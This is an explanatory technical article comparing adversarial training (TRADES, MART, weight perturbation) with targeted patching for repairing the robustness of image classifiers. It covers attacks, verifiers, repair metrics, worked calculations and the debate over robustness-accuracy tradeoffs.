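# Adversarial training versus targeted patching for repairing neural network robustness

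## The failure to be repaired and how a repair is measured

Adversarial training and targeted patching are two ways to repair a neural network that gives wrong answers when someone slightly alters its input. Most of these networks are image classifiers. A classifier $N$ takes the pixel values $x$ of a picture, computes a list of scores $N(x)$ with one score for each label, and outputs the label with the highest score, $C_N(x) = \arg\max_i N(x)_i$. Adversarial training retrains the whole network on altered inputs. Targeted patching starts from a list of known failures and corrects them with a small change that leaves most or all of the network as it was.

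An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly, on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The classifier GoogLeNet labeled a photograph of a panda "panda", but it labeled the same photograph "gibbon" after the addition of a pattern too faint for the eye to notice. Choosing the pattern deliberately matters because random noise of the same strength raises a class's score at some pixels and lowers it at others, and the effects mostly cancel.

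In a chosen pattern, the effects of small pixel changes add up. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$, then moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum increases the score by $\epsilon m n$. The change at each pixel stays just as small in a larger picture, but the total grows with $n$, and a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same method to work, and the attack they built on that assumption succeeds against a wide range of networks.

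### Radius and local robustness

How slight an alteration must be is a matter of convention, and the convention is a number called the *radius*: the largest change that an attacker may make to any single input value, written $r$ or $\epsilon$. Mathematicians call this way of measuring distance the $L_\infty$ norm. It depends only on the value that changed most, so shifting every pixel by 8 levels and shifting one pixel by 8 levels count as equally large. All the inputs within the radius of a given input $x_0$ form the set

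$$B(x_0, r) = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le r\},$$

which the literature calls a ball, although it has the shape of a box. Digital pictures usually store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, hence radii such as 8/255. The panda needed only a single level.

A network is *locally robust* at $x_0$ if it gives every input in that ball the same label:

$$C_N(x) = C_N(x_0) \quad \text{for all } x \in B(x_0, r).$$

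GoogLeNet is not locally robust at the panda, because the picture it labels "gibbon" lies inside the ball. The definition does not include the true label, so a network that labeled the whole ball "gibbon" would be locally robust at the panda despite misclassifying it.

Repair studies use a few public image collections, each with its usual attack radii. MNIST holds small grayscale scans of handwritten digits, and *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 for it, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 holds color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and cats. Its usual radius is 8/255, with 4/255 as a milder one. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the usual radius is 2/255 or 4/255. ImageNet has over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and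 *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a radius of 0.007 for it, a little under 2/255.

The MNIST radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius. A person can still read a digit after a shift of that size because almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper. Beyond 0.5 the task becomes impossible, since an attacker could turn every image into the same gray. Success at 0.3 on MNIST therefore does not show that a method would work at a comparable radius on photographs.

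### Attacks and verifiers

Nobody can check local robustness by trying every picture in the ball. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, each of which can take up to 17 levels within a radius of 8/255, so the number of combinations has about 3,780 digits. Researchers instead use an attack, which searches the ball for one bad picture, or a verifier, which tries to prove that the ball contains none.

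The simplest attack is the one behind the panda, the *fast gradient sign method* or FGSM. Training a network means lowering a loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a change would make the answer worse. FGSM keeps only the sign of each direction and takes one step of the full radius:

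$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. One pass backward through the network is all it costs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had an MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on unaltered test digits, and FGSM at radius 0.3 brought it down to 6.4%.

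*Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ instead, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the picture back to the nearest point in the ball whenever a step takes it outside. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test pictures it classified correctly, was 87.3%. At a radius of 8/255, it classified 56.1% correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20, so more steps made the attack stronger. *Robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, therefore means little without knowing the attack, the number of steps and the radius.

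To spare the evaluator such choices, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another label; and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per picture. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Different attacks succeed on different pictures, so fewer inputs count as robust under the combined test than under any single attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark. Because its settings are fixed, however, an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defense can succeed where AutoAttack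 fails.

An attack that finds nothing proves nothing. A verifier, by contrast, computes bounds on the network's scores that hold over a whole region at once. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, describe the usual procedure. The verifier starts from the range of each pixel in the ball and works through the layers. The difficulty is the nonlinear unit, most often a ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input $z$ and passes a positive one through unchanged. If $z$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the verifier encloses the output between two straight lines:

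$$k z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

Suppose $z$ ranges from −1 to 3. At $z = 0$ the true output is 0, but the upper line gives 0.75. Because all the bounds are straight lines, the verifier can trace them back to the pixels and compute a guaranteed lower bound on "panda score minus gibbon score" over the ball. If that bound is above zero, and the same holds for every other wrong label, the network is locally robust at the panda.

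The slack of 0.75 is harmless in one unit, but it accumulates over many layers, and the verifier may then fail to prove a true property. Verifiers of this kind are called incomplete, and they handle networks of around 100,000 neurons. Complete verifiers always reach a yes or no given enough time, but according to Ma and colleagues they handle only hundreds of neurons. As Silva and Najafirad (2020) explain in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, an attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball and a verifier gives an upper bound. For large networks the gap between these bounds is often wide, and much of what repair studies report lies between them.

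### What retraining and patching need

Once an attack has exposed failures in a network, its operator can retrain it or patch it. Adversarial training runs new attacks on the network throughout training and teaches it to handle the resulting inputs correctly. TRADES, a widely used variant, adds a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack. Both methods require a full training set and control of the weights, and they take much more computation than ordinary training because every training step includes an attack.

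Retraining is not always practical. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out that the original training data may be private medical records, may have been deleted to comply with privacy rules, or may have been lost. They estimated that training even SqueezeNet, a compact ImageNet network, takes days or weeks. Retraining also changes the whole network, so it can cause errors on inputs the network previously handled correctly.

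Patching needs far less data. It starts from a *repair set* of known failures, often 50 to 1,000. Methods that search for faulty neurons generally also need correctly classified inputs, while several methods with a mathematical guarantee use only the failures. Any method that solves for new weights or computes a verifier's bounds still needs access to the weights, which Ma and colleagues assume the person making the repair has. Computing time depends heavily on the size of the repair set. On a small MNIST network at radius 0.05, the patching method of Chi and colleagues took 14 seconds for 50 failures and almost 13 minutes for 1,000.

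### Three goals that look alike

People who speak of "fixing" the panda may mean quite different things by it.

*Point repair* has the modest goal of correcting the network's output on a list of specific inputs. If the list includes an altered photograph of a panda, the repaired network must label it "panda", and it must label every other picture on the list correctly. The repair guarantees nothing about pictures that are not on the list.

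*Region repair* aims to correct every input in a region around each listed failure. For the panda, the region is the ball around the original photograph, so the repaired network must be locally robust there. Since the altered photograph lies in that ball, region repair includes point repair, provided the original label was right. The region need not be a ball. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repair along the line between a clean MNIST digit and the same digit under artificial fog, requiring the right label at every density of fog in between. A line has one dimension, whereas the ball around an MNIST digit has 784, one for each pixel. The number of dimensions largely determines which methods can repair the region.

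The third goal is to raise robust accuracy on unseen inputs, so that the network resists attacks on photographs that appear in no repair set. Neither point repair nor region repair guarantees this. A network can be provably robust at a hundred listed pandas and still misclassify another under an FGSM attack. Adversarial training is designed to improve robustness on unseen inputs, but it does not guarantee the result for any particular picture, so a retrained network with much better robust accuracy may still label the original failure "gibbon".

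The right goal depends on the threat. If an attacker might tamper with one particular stop sign, region repair around pictures of that sign addresses the threat. If the attacker can choose any picture, the network needs robust accuracy on unseen inputs, and a perfect score on the repair set is nearly irrelevant.

### The five measures

Chi and colleagues use five measures that together cover all three goals. In these measures, $N$ is the original network and $F$ is the repaired one. The repair set comes from $n$ original inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $x_i^*$ is the adversarial example that an attack found within radius $r$ of $x_i$. The test set $D_t$ contains ordinary inputs that were not used in the repair, and $\ell_x$ is the true label of an input $x$.

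*Repair success rate* (RSR) is the share of listed failures that the repaired network now labels as the original network labeled the unaltered input:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{|\{i : C_F(x_i^*) = C_N(x_i)\}|}{n}.$$

*Repair generalization rate* (RGR) is the share of correct labels on a second collection $D_g$ of adversarial examples from the same balls. Chi and colleagues take ten per ball, all different from the listed ones:

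$$\mathrm{RGR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_g : C_F(x) = \ell_x\}|}{|D_g|}.$$

*Drawdown* (DD) is the clean accuracy lost through the repair, in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{DD} = \frac{|\{x \in D_t : C_N(x) = \ell_x\}| - |\{x \in D_t : C_F(x) = \ell_x\}|}{|D_t|}.$$

*Defense success rate* (DSR) comes from a new round of attacks, this time on the repaired network. Let $AA(F, B)$ be the set of altered inputs that AutoAttack produces against $F$ within a ball $B$. Then DSR is the share of repair-set balls in which none of them changes the label:

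$$\mathrm{DSR} = \frac{|\{i : C_F(x) = C_N(x_i) \text{ for all } x \in AA(F, B(x_i, r))\}|}{n}.$$

*Defense generalization success rate* (DGSR) is the same calculation over the test set:

$$\mathrm{DGSR} = \frac{|\{x \in D_t : C_F(x') = C_N(x) \text{ for all } x' \in AA(F, B(x, r))\}|}{|D_t|}.$$

RSR measures point repair. RGR and DSR give evidence about region repair, but only a verifier can prove it. DGSR is the measure for unseen inputs.

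The measures can give very different results for the same repair, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and AutoAttack at the chosen radius can change its label on all 10,000. The repair set holds 100 adversarial examples, including the panda. A programmer repairs the classifier by adding a lookup table that stores these 100 pictures with their correct labels. If an incoming picture matches a stored one pixel for pixel, the program returns the stored label. Otherwise it returns the old network's output. All 100 listed failures are now classified correctly, so RSR is 100%. No test picture is in the table, so drawdown is zero. But a picture that differs from a stored one by one level in one pixel is still classified by the old network. The thousand further adversarial examples in $D_g$ still succeed, AutoAttack finds a new one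 in each of the 100 balls, and it also succeeds on all 10,000 test pictures, so RGR, DSR and DGSR are all 0%.

Nobody would deploy the lookup table, but a serious method can end up with nearly the same profile. PRDNN, the point-repair method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, guarantees the right label at every listed input. Chi and colleagues applied it to 1,000 failures of a small convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.1:

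| Measure | Lookup table (invented) | PRDNN on an MNIST network |
|---|---|---|
| Repair success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Repair generalization rate | 0% | 90.3% |
| Drawdown | 0 points | 2.4 points |
| Defense success rate | 0% | 0% |
| Defense generalization success rate | 0% | 0% |

PRDNN's guarantee, which covers only the points being repaired, held, and the repair also fixed nine in ten of the other adversarial examples from the same balls. AutoAttack still found an adversarial example in every ball. Both results are possible because RGR is an average over a fixed sample of points, while DSR counts a ball as a failure if there is a single bad point anywhere in it. A high RGR is therefore weak evidence that a region is safe.

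### Reading the figures

DGSR is close to robust accuracy but not identical. Its formula compares the label under attack with the original network's label rather than the true one, so a test picture that the original network misclassified counts as a success if it keeps the same wrong label under attack. The difference is small for a network that is right on 97% of test pictures, but it could be large for one of the Tiny ImageNet networks that Chi and colleagues repaired, which has a clean accuracy of 64.4%.

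Drawdown is a net figure, in which newly correct pictures offset newly misclassified ones. You et al. therefore also report the *negative flip rate*, the share of test inputs that were right before the repair and wrong after it. One of the methods they tested, Editable Training, lowered a network's accuracy on a variant of CIFAR-10 by less than half a point, yet 12.45% of the test pictures went from right to wrong. An operator who has learned where the old network can be trusted would notice that immediately. Losses can also be concentrated in one class. With ten equally common classes, a repair that makes the network newly misclassify a tenth of all cat pictures and changes nothing else has a drawdown of one point. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) raises this concern about repairs of networks with a planted trigger, where overall accuracy can be good despite substantial losses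 in single classes, but the same arithmetic applies to other repairs.

Terminology also varies between studies. *Arachne* (2019) reports a repair rate (the share of faulty inputs corrected) and a break rate (the share of correct inputs spoiled), both calculated on the inputs supplied for the repair. *RepTran* (2026) uses the same names for rates measured on a separate test set, which is a much harder test. Sotoudeh and Thakur call RSR "efficacy" and use "generalization" to mean the gain in accuracy rather than the final accuracy, so they recorded a rise from 19.5% to 65.5% on unseen foggy digits as 46%.

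Using test data to make or select a repair inflates the measured result. You and colleagues found studies that had used part of the test set to make the repair, or had picked the best version of the repaired network by its test score. In their own experiments, they kept four separate data sets for training, choosing between versions, repair and the final test. For CIFAR-10, they took half of the 10,000 official test images out of the final test to use as repair data.

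## Retraining with TRADES

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each picture in that average with the worst picture in its ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of training pictures against the current weights, then makes a normal weight update on the attacked copies with their correct labels. The network never trains directly on the unaltered pictures, which serve only as starting points for the attack.

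This works only if PGD gets close to the true maximum, which nobody can check exactly. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several test pictures. The runs ended far apart, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The ball could still contain an isolated picture with a much higher loss that PGD didn't find.

The weight update is also open to doubt, because the worst picture changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst picture is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLU units are not smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The main support for the update is experimental, since the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily throughout training.

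The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at a large radius, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of pictures that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) report in *SORA* that within a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD can drop to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM climbs, sometimes above clean accuracy. They trace the collapse to an attack that always moves pictures by the same large amount, so the network learns to handle pictures at that distance but not those at smaller distances.

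Robustness also requires a larger network and lowers clean accuracy. Under PGD training, small networks that could learn their task well from unaltered pictures ended up giving every picture the same label. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did much better, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% under ordinary training. The radius is the only setting in the worst-case objective that controls this tradeoff, and TRADES adds another.

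### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began with two classes, labeled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, and a network that outputs a single score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. An input counts toward the *robust error* if any point in its ball gets the wrong sign. That can happen because the network already misclassifies the unaltered input, which is *natural error*. Or the network classifies the input correctly but the decision boundary passes within the radius, which is *boundary error*. No input can be in both groups, so

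$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 pictures and another 35 lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across it, its robust error is 45%. The equation is true by definition, so it holds for any classifier. It is useful because a training method can weight the two parts differently.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example in which the parts conflict completely. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide that interval into bands exactly as wide as the radius $\epsilon$ and label them alternately −1 and +1, starting with −1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ there are ten bands, so 0.17 belongs to class +1 and 0.23 to class −1. The most accurate classifier follows the bands and has no natural error. But every number lies within 0.1 of a neighboring band, so an attacker can always change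 the prediction, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that outputs +1 for everything has a natural error of 50%. No attack can change its prediction, so its boundary error is zero and its robust error is also 50%, lower than that of the most accurate classifier.

In this example, moving 0.17 to 0.23 changes the true class of the input, so the accurate classifier labels the "attacked" input correctly, whereas a change of 8/255 does not turn a photograph of a cat into one of a ship. The example therefore proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must do so on CIFAR-10. The small networks that gave every picture the same label had also found the constant solution, but they did so because they lacked the capacity for anything better.

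### What the theorem guarantees

Training cannot minimize these errors directly, because the number of mistakes stays constant as the weights change and then jumps. It needs a surrogate loss $\phi$ that has a usable gradient and is large when the sign is wrong. One example is the hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1-\alpha, 0)$, where $\alpha$ is the score times the true label.

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires $\phi$ to be non-negative, with $\phi(0) \ge 1$, and to be *classification-calibrated*. Calibration means that wherever one class is likelier than the other, giving the score the sign of the less likely class costs strictly more, on average, than the best free choice. Under these conditions, for two classes, any score function $f$, any data distribution and any $\lambda > 0$,

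$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in B(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big).$$

Here $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach, $R_\phi(f)$ is the average surrogate loss on unaltered inputs, and $R^*_\phi$ is its minimum. The function $\psi$ converts surrogate loss into classification error and depends only on $\phi$. For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$, so $\psi$ can be omitted.

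The proof uses an older result on calibrated losses to bound the excess natural error by the term with $\psi^{-1}$. For the boundary error, when an attack flips the sign of the network's output, $f(X')f(X)$ is negative. The losses that Zhang and colleagues list are at least 1 for negative values, so the surrogate counts every flip as at least one error. It also counts flips on inputs that the network already misclassified, although these are not part of the boundary error.

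Zhang and colleagues describe this as the tightest possible bound over all distributions and classifiers, which is easy to misread. They prove that, for losses that shrink to zero as $\alpha$ grows and any excess error between 0 and 1, some distribution, classifier and $\lambda$ bring the two sides arbitrarily close. Subtracting any positive constant from the right-hand side would therefore make the bound fail in some cases.

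Although the bound is tight in the worst case, it may be loose for a particular network. The worst case in the proof has two inputs, each at least as likely to be +1 as −1, and a classifier that outputs a negative score everywhere. No attack can change its label, so all of its error is natural error, and a small enough $\lambda$ makes the boundary surrogate vanish. Because this case contains no adversarial examples, it doesn't show how closely the surrogate follows the boundary error of a network that has many of them. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) gives tighter two-class bounds, which is consistent with the tightness claim because a bound can be smaller in most cases and still agree in the worst one.

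Zhang and colleagues also measured the gap on a real task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 3 at radius 0.1. With $\lambda = 2$, the robust error was 0.57%, and the right-hand side exceeded the left by 0.67 percentage points. The bound was therefore about twice the error it was supposed to track, on one of the easiest tasks in the field. They call such differences very small, which is true only in absolute terms.

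A low surrogate loss guarantees a low robust error, but minimizing the surrogate does not necessarily minimize the robust error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) discusses a counterexample for the kind of worst-case loss that Mądry and colleagues minimize. Both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius $\epsilon$, and the score is $1/n$ everywhere except at the center, where it is $-1/n$. If $\phi$ is convex, as most common losses are, the attacked loss approaches its lowest possible value as $n$ grows. But an attacker can move any input to the center or away from it, so the classifier fails on every input, while a constant classifier would fail on half. Frank considers such cases atypical. For data without isolated lumps of probability, they arise only when the best robust classifier is not essentially unique.

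### The loss and the algorithm

Practical classifiers have more than two classes, and they turn their scores into a list of probabilities $p(x)$ that add up to 1. The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, $-\ln p_y(x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. To compare two lists of probabilities, TRADES uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

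which is zero when the lists are equal and grows as they move apart. The TRADES loss for one picture is

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big).$$

The weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$, and a larger value favors robustness. To get from the theorem to the training loss, Zhang and colleagues dropped $\psi^{-1}$, moved $\lambda$ outside the surrogate and replaced the product of two scores with a divergence between two lists of class probabilities. They present the extension to many classes as a heuristic. The theorem motivates the loss used in practice but does not cover that loss.

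Training repeats the following steps. The figures are those that Zhang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255.

1. Take a batch of 128 training pictures and compute the network's probabilities $p(x)$ for each.
2. Copy each picture and add faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Without noise the copy equals the original, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, and so is its gradient. The attack would never move.
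3. Run PGD on the copy for ten steps of 0.007, with the divergence from the clean prediction in place of the usual loss:
$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x' + 0.007\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))\big).$$
4. Compute the cross-entropy on the original and the divergence between original and copy, add them with weight $\beta$, and average over the batch.
5. Update all the weights by one gradient step that lowers this average.

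The ten attack steps need ten gradient computations on top of the one for the weights. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training in general takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

Standard adversarial training searches for the picture with the highest cross-entropy, so it needs the correct label. TRADES searches for the picture whose prediction differs most from the clean picture's, even if the clean prediction is wrong. The divergence term can therefore use unlabeled pictures, but it can also reinforce mistakes. If the network labels a ship "cat", the attack may well move the prediction toward "ship", and the penalty then trains the network to stay with "cat". Only the cross-entropy term trains it toward "ship".

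### One update by hand

Suppose there are two labels, panda and gibbon. The network gives a panda picture the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and after the attack it gives (0.6, 0.4). The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.365 - 0.139 = 0.226.$$

The loss is therefore about 0.33 at $\beta = 1$, with the divergence making up two thirds of the total, and 1.46 at $\beta = 6$, with the divergence making up 93%. The loss of standard adversarial training would be $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, regardless of the clean prediction.

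To see where the update leads, let $g$ be the panda score minus the gibbon score on the clean picture, and $g'$ the same gap on the attacked picture. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 correspond to $g \approx 2.20$ and $g' \approx 0.41$. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial g} \approx -0.1 + 0.161\,\beta, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial g'} = -0.3\,\beta.$$

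The −0.1 comes from the cross-entropy, which pushes the network to be surer of "panda" on the clean picture. Everything else comes from the divergence. It raises the panda score on the attacked picture, and it also *lowers* the panda score on the clean one, because two predictions can agree by meeting in the middle. Even at $\beta = 1$ the pull toward the middle is stronger (0.161 against 0.1). If the update could move the two gaps independently, a step of size 0.5 would have these effects:

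| Probability of "panda" | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Attacked picture | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

A real update changes weights that all the pictures share, so the numbers for one picture would be different. But the arithmetic shows that a high $\beta$ lowers the network's confidence somewhat on clean pictures and raises it more on attacked ones. For a clean picture close to the decision boundary, that loss can lead to a wrong label. A network with the same output for every input has zero divergence, and Zhang and colleagues note that in the example with the bands, TRADES tends to the constant classifier as $\beta$ grows without limit.

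The divergence can make training unstable when there are many labels. Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *THAT*, found that TRADES failed to converge on ImageNet. They attribute this to the sum over 1,000 labels, nearly all of which have tiny probabilities that don't affect the decision. Each of these labels adds little to the divergence, but their total can be large. If 990 labels have a clean probability of 0.0001 each and the attack reduces each to 0.00001, together they contribute about 0.23, as much as the whole divergence in the panda example.

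### The original results

Zhang and colleagues tested TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network of the type that Mądry and colleagues had used. They attacked it at radius 0.031 with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

At $\beta = 1$, TRADES had slightly higher accuracy than standard adversarial training, both on clean inputs and under attack. Raising $\beta$ to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and increased accuracy under attack by 7.5 points. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TRADES at $\beta = 6$ reached 96.07% under PGD, barely above the 96.01% for standard adversarial training. TRADES also won the robust-model track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, a competition on Tiny ImageNet with about 2,000 submissions.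 Attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

These figures are out of date, partly because attacks have improved. On the public code page for TRADES, Zhang, Yu and colleagues list later attacks on the same trained networks. AutoAttack reduced the 56.61% figure to 53.08%, and a 2020 variant of PGD reduced it to 52.92%. The MNIST figure fell from 96.07% to 92.46%. The training recipe has changed little, though, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still uses the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack, at $\beta = 5$ and radius 4/255.

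### MART and adversarial weight perturbation

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) introduces MART, which focuses on pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack. Wang and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 without attacking the 13% of training pictures that a network had misclassified, and robustness dropped sharply. Sparing an equal number of correctly classified pictures made little difference. MART therefore multiplies the divergence by $1 - p_y(x)$, so the divergence keeps only a tenth of its value on the panda picture but most of its value on a misclassified one. MART also computes the cross-entropy on the attacked picture, as standard adversarial training does, adds a penalty on the strongest wrong label, and uses an attack that maximizes cross-entropy.

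Adversarial weight perturbation keeps the same loss but changes how the update is computed. It aims to narrow the gap in accuracy between training and test pictures, which is far wider under attack than in ordinary training. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on 84% of its training pictures after 200 epochs but on only 43% of test pictures. The method attacks the weights as well as the pictures. After step 3, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss of the whole batch, limiting each layer's shift in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. It computes the update at the shifted weights, then applies it to the original ones. This favors networks whose loss stays low when the weights change a little.

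In the same study, MART beat TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points under 20-step PGD but trailed it by 2.0 under AutoAttack, so its apparent advantage depended on the weaker attack. Weight perturbation raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.08% to 56.17% and added about 8% to training time. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), most of the gain from weight perturbation comes from suppressing overfitting to the attacked training images, and shifting the weights too far makes the network less robust.

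## Choosing the radius, weight, data and network for retraining

Adversarial training almost always lowers a network's clean accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the training radius, the weight β, the training data and the network itself, all of which the person retraining the network chooses. Researchers have disagreed since 2018 about whether any choice could avoid the loss entirely.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

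In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which gaining robustness unavoidably lowers accuracy. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals $y$ in 95% of cases, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but their average has the same sign as $y$ 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature.

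An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so the average of the weak features has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either −1 or +1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

No classifier can have the best of both. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

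$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. The factor comes from inputs whose strong and weak features disagree. Under attack, the strong feature is usually correct. Without an attack, the features disagree when the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are correct. The classifier cannot distinguish these cases, and disagreement is 19 times as common under attack (95% against 5%), so each point of clean accuracy it gives up raises robust accuracy by at most 19 points. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the task.

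Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubted that photographs resemble this task. They measured the distance between classes in real image datasets, using the same metric as the attack radius. Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, while attacks of radius 0.031 on both images could bring them only 0.062 closer. MNIST digits of different classes differ by at least 0.737, which is more than the 0.6 that attacks of radius 0.3 on both images could close. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the minimum distance is 0.094 after removing three duplicate or very noisy images.

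If inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier that is robust at radius $r$ exists. It gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. An attack that moves a cat picture by at most $r$ leaves it at least $r$ away from any picture of something else. The construction needs the set of all possible cat pictures, which nobody has, so it proves that the classifier exists but not that training can find it. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in that theorem overlap. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong, and its normally distributed features can take any value in either class.

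The main disagreement is about which case applies to photographs. Distances between existing images are weaker evidence than they seem, because an attacker creates new images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify CIFAR-10 pictures that AutoAttack had altered at 8/255 to fool their best network. From the answers, they estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked pictures. The study was small, but it suggests that no classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy at this radius, even if training images of different classes are far apart.

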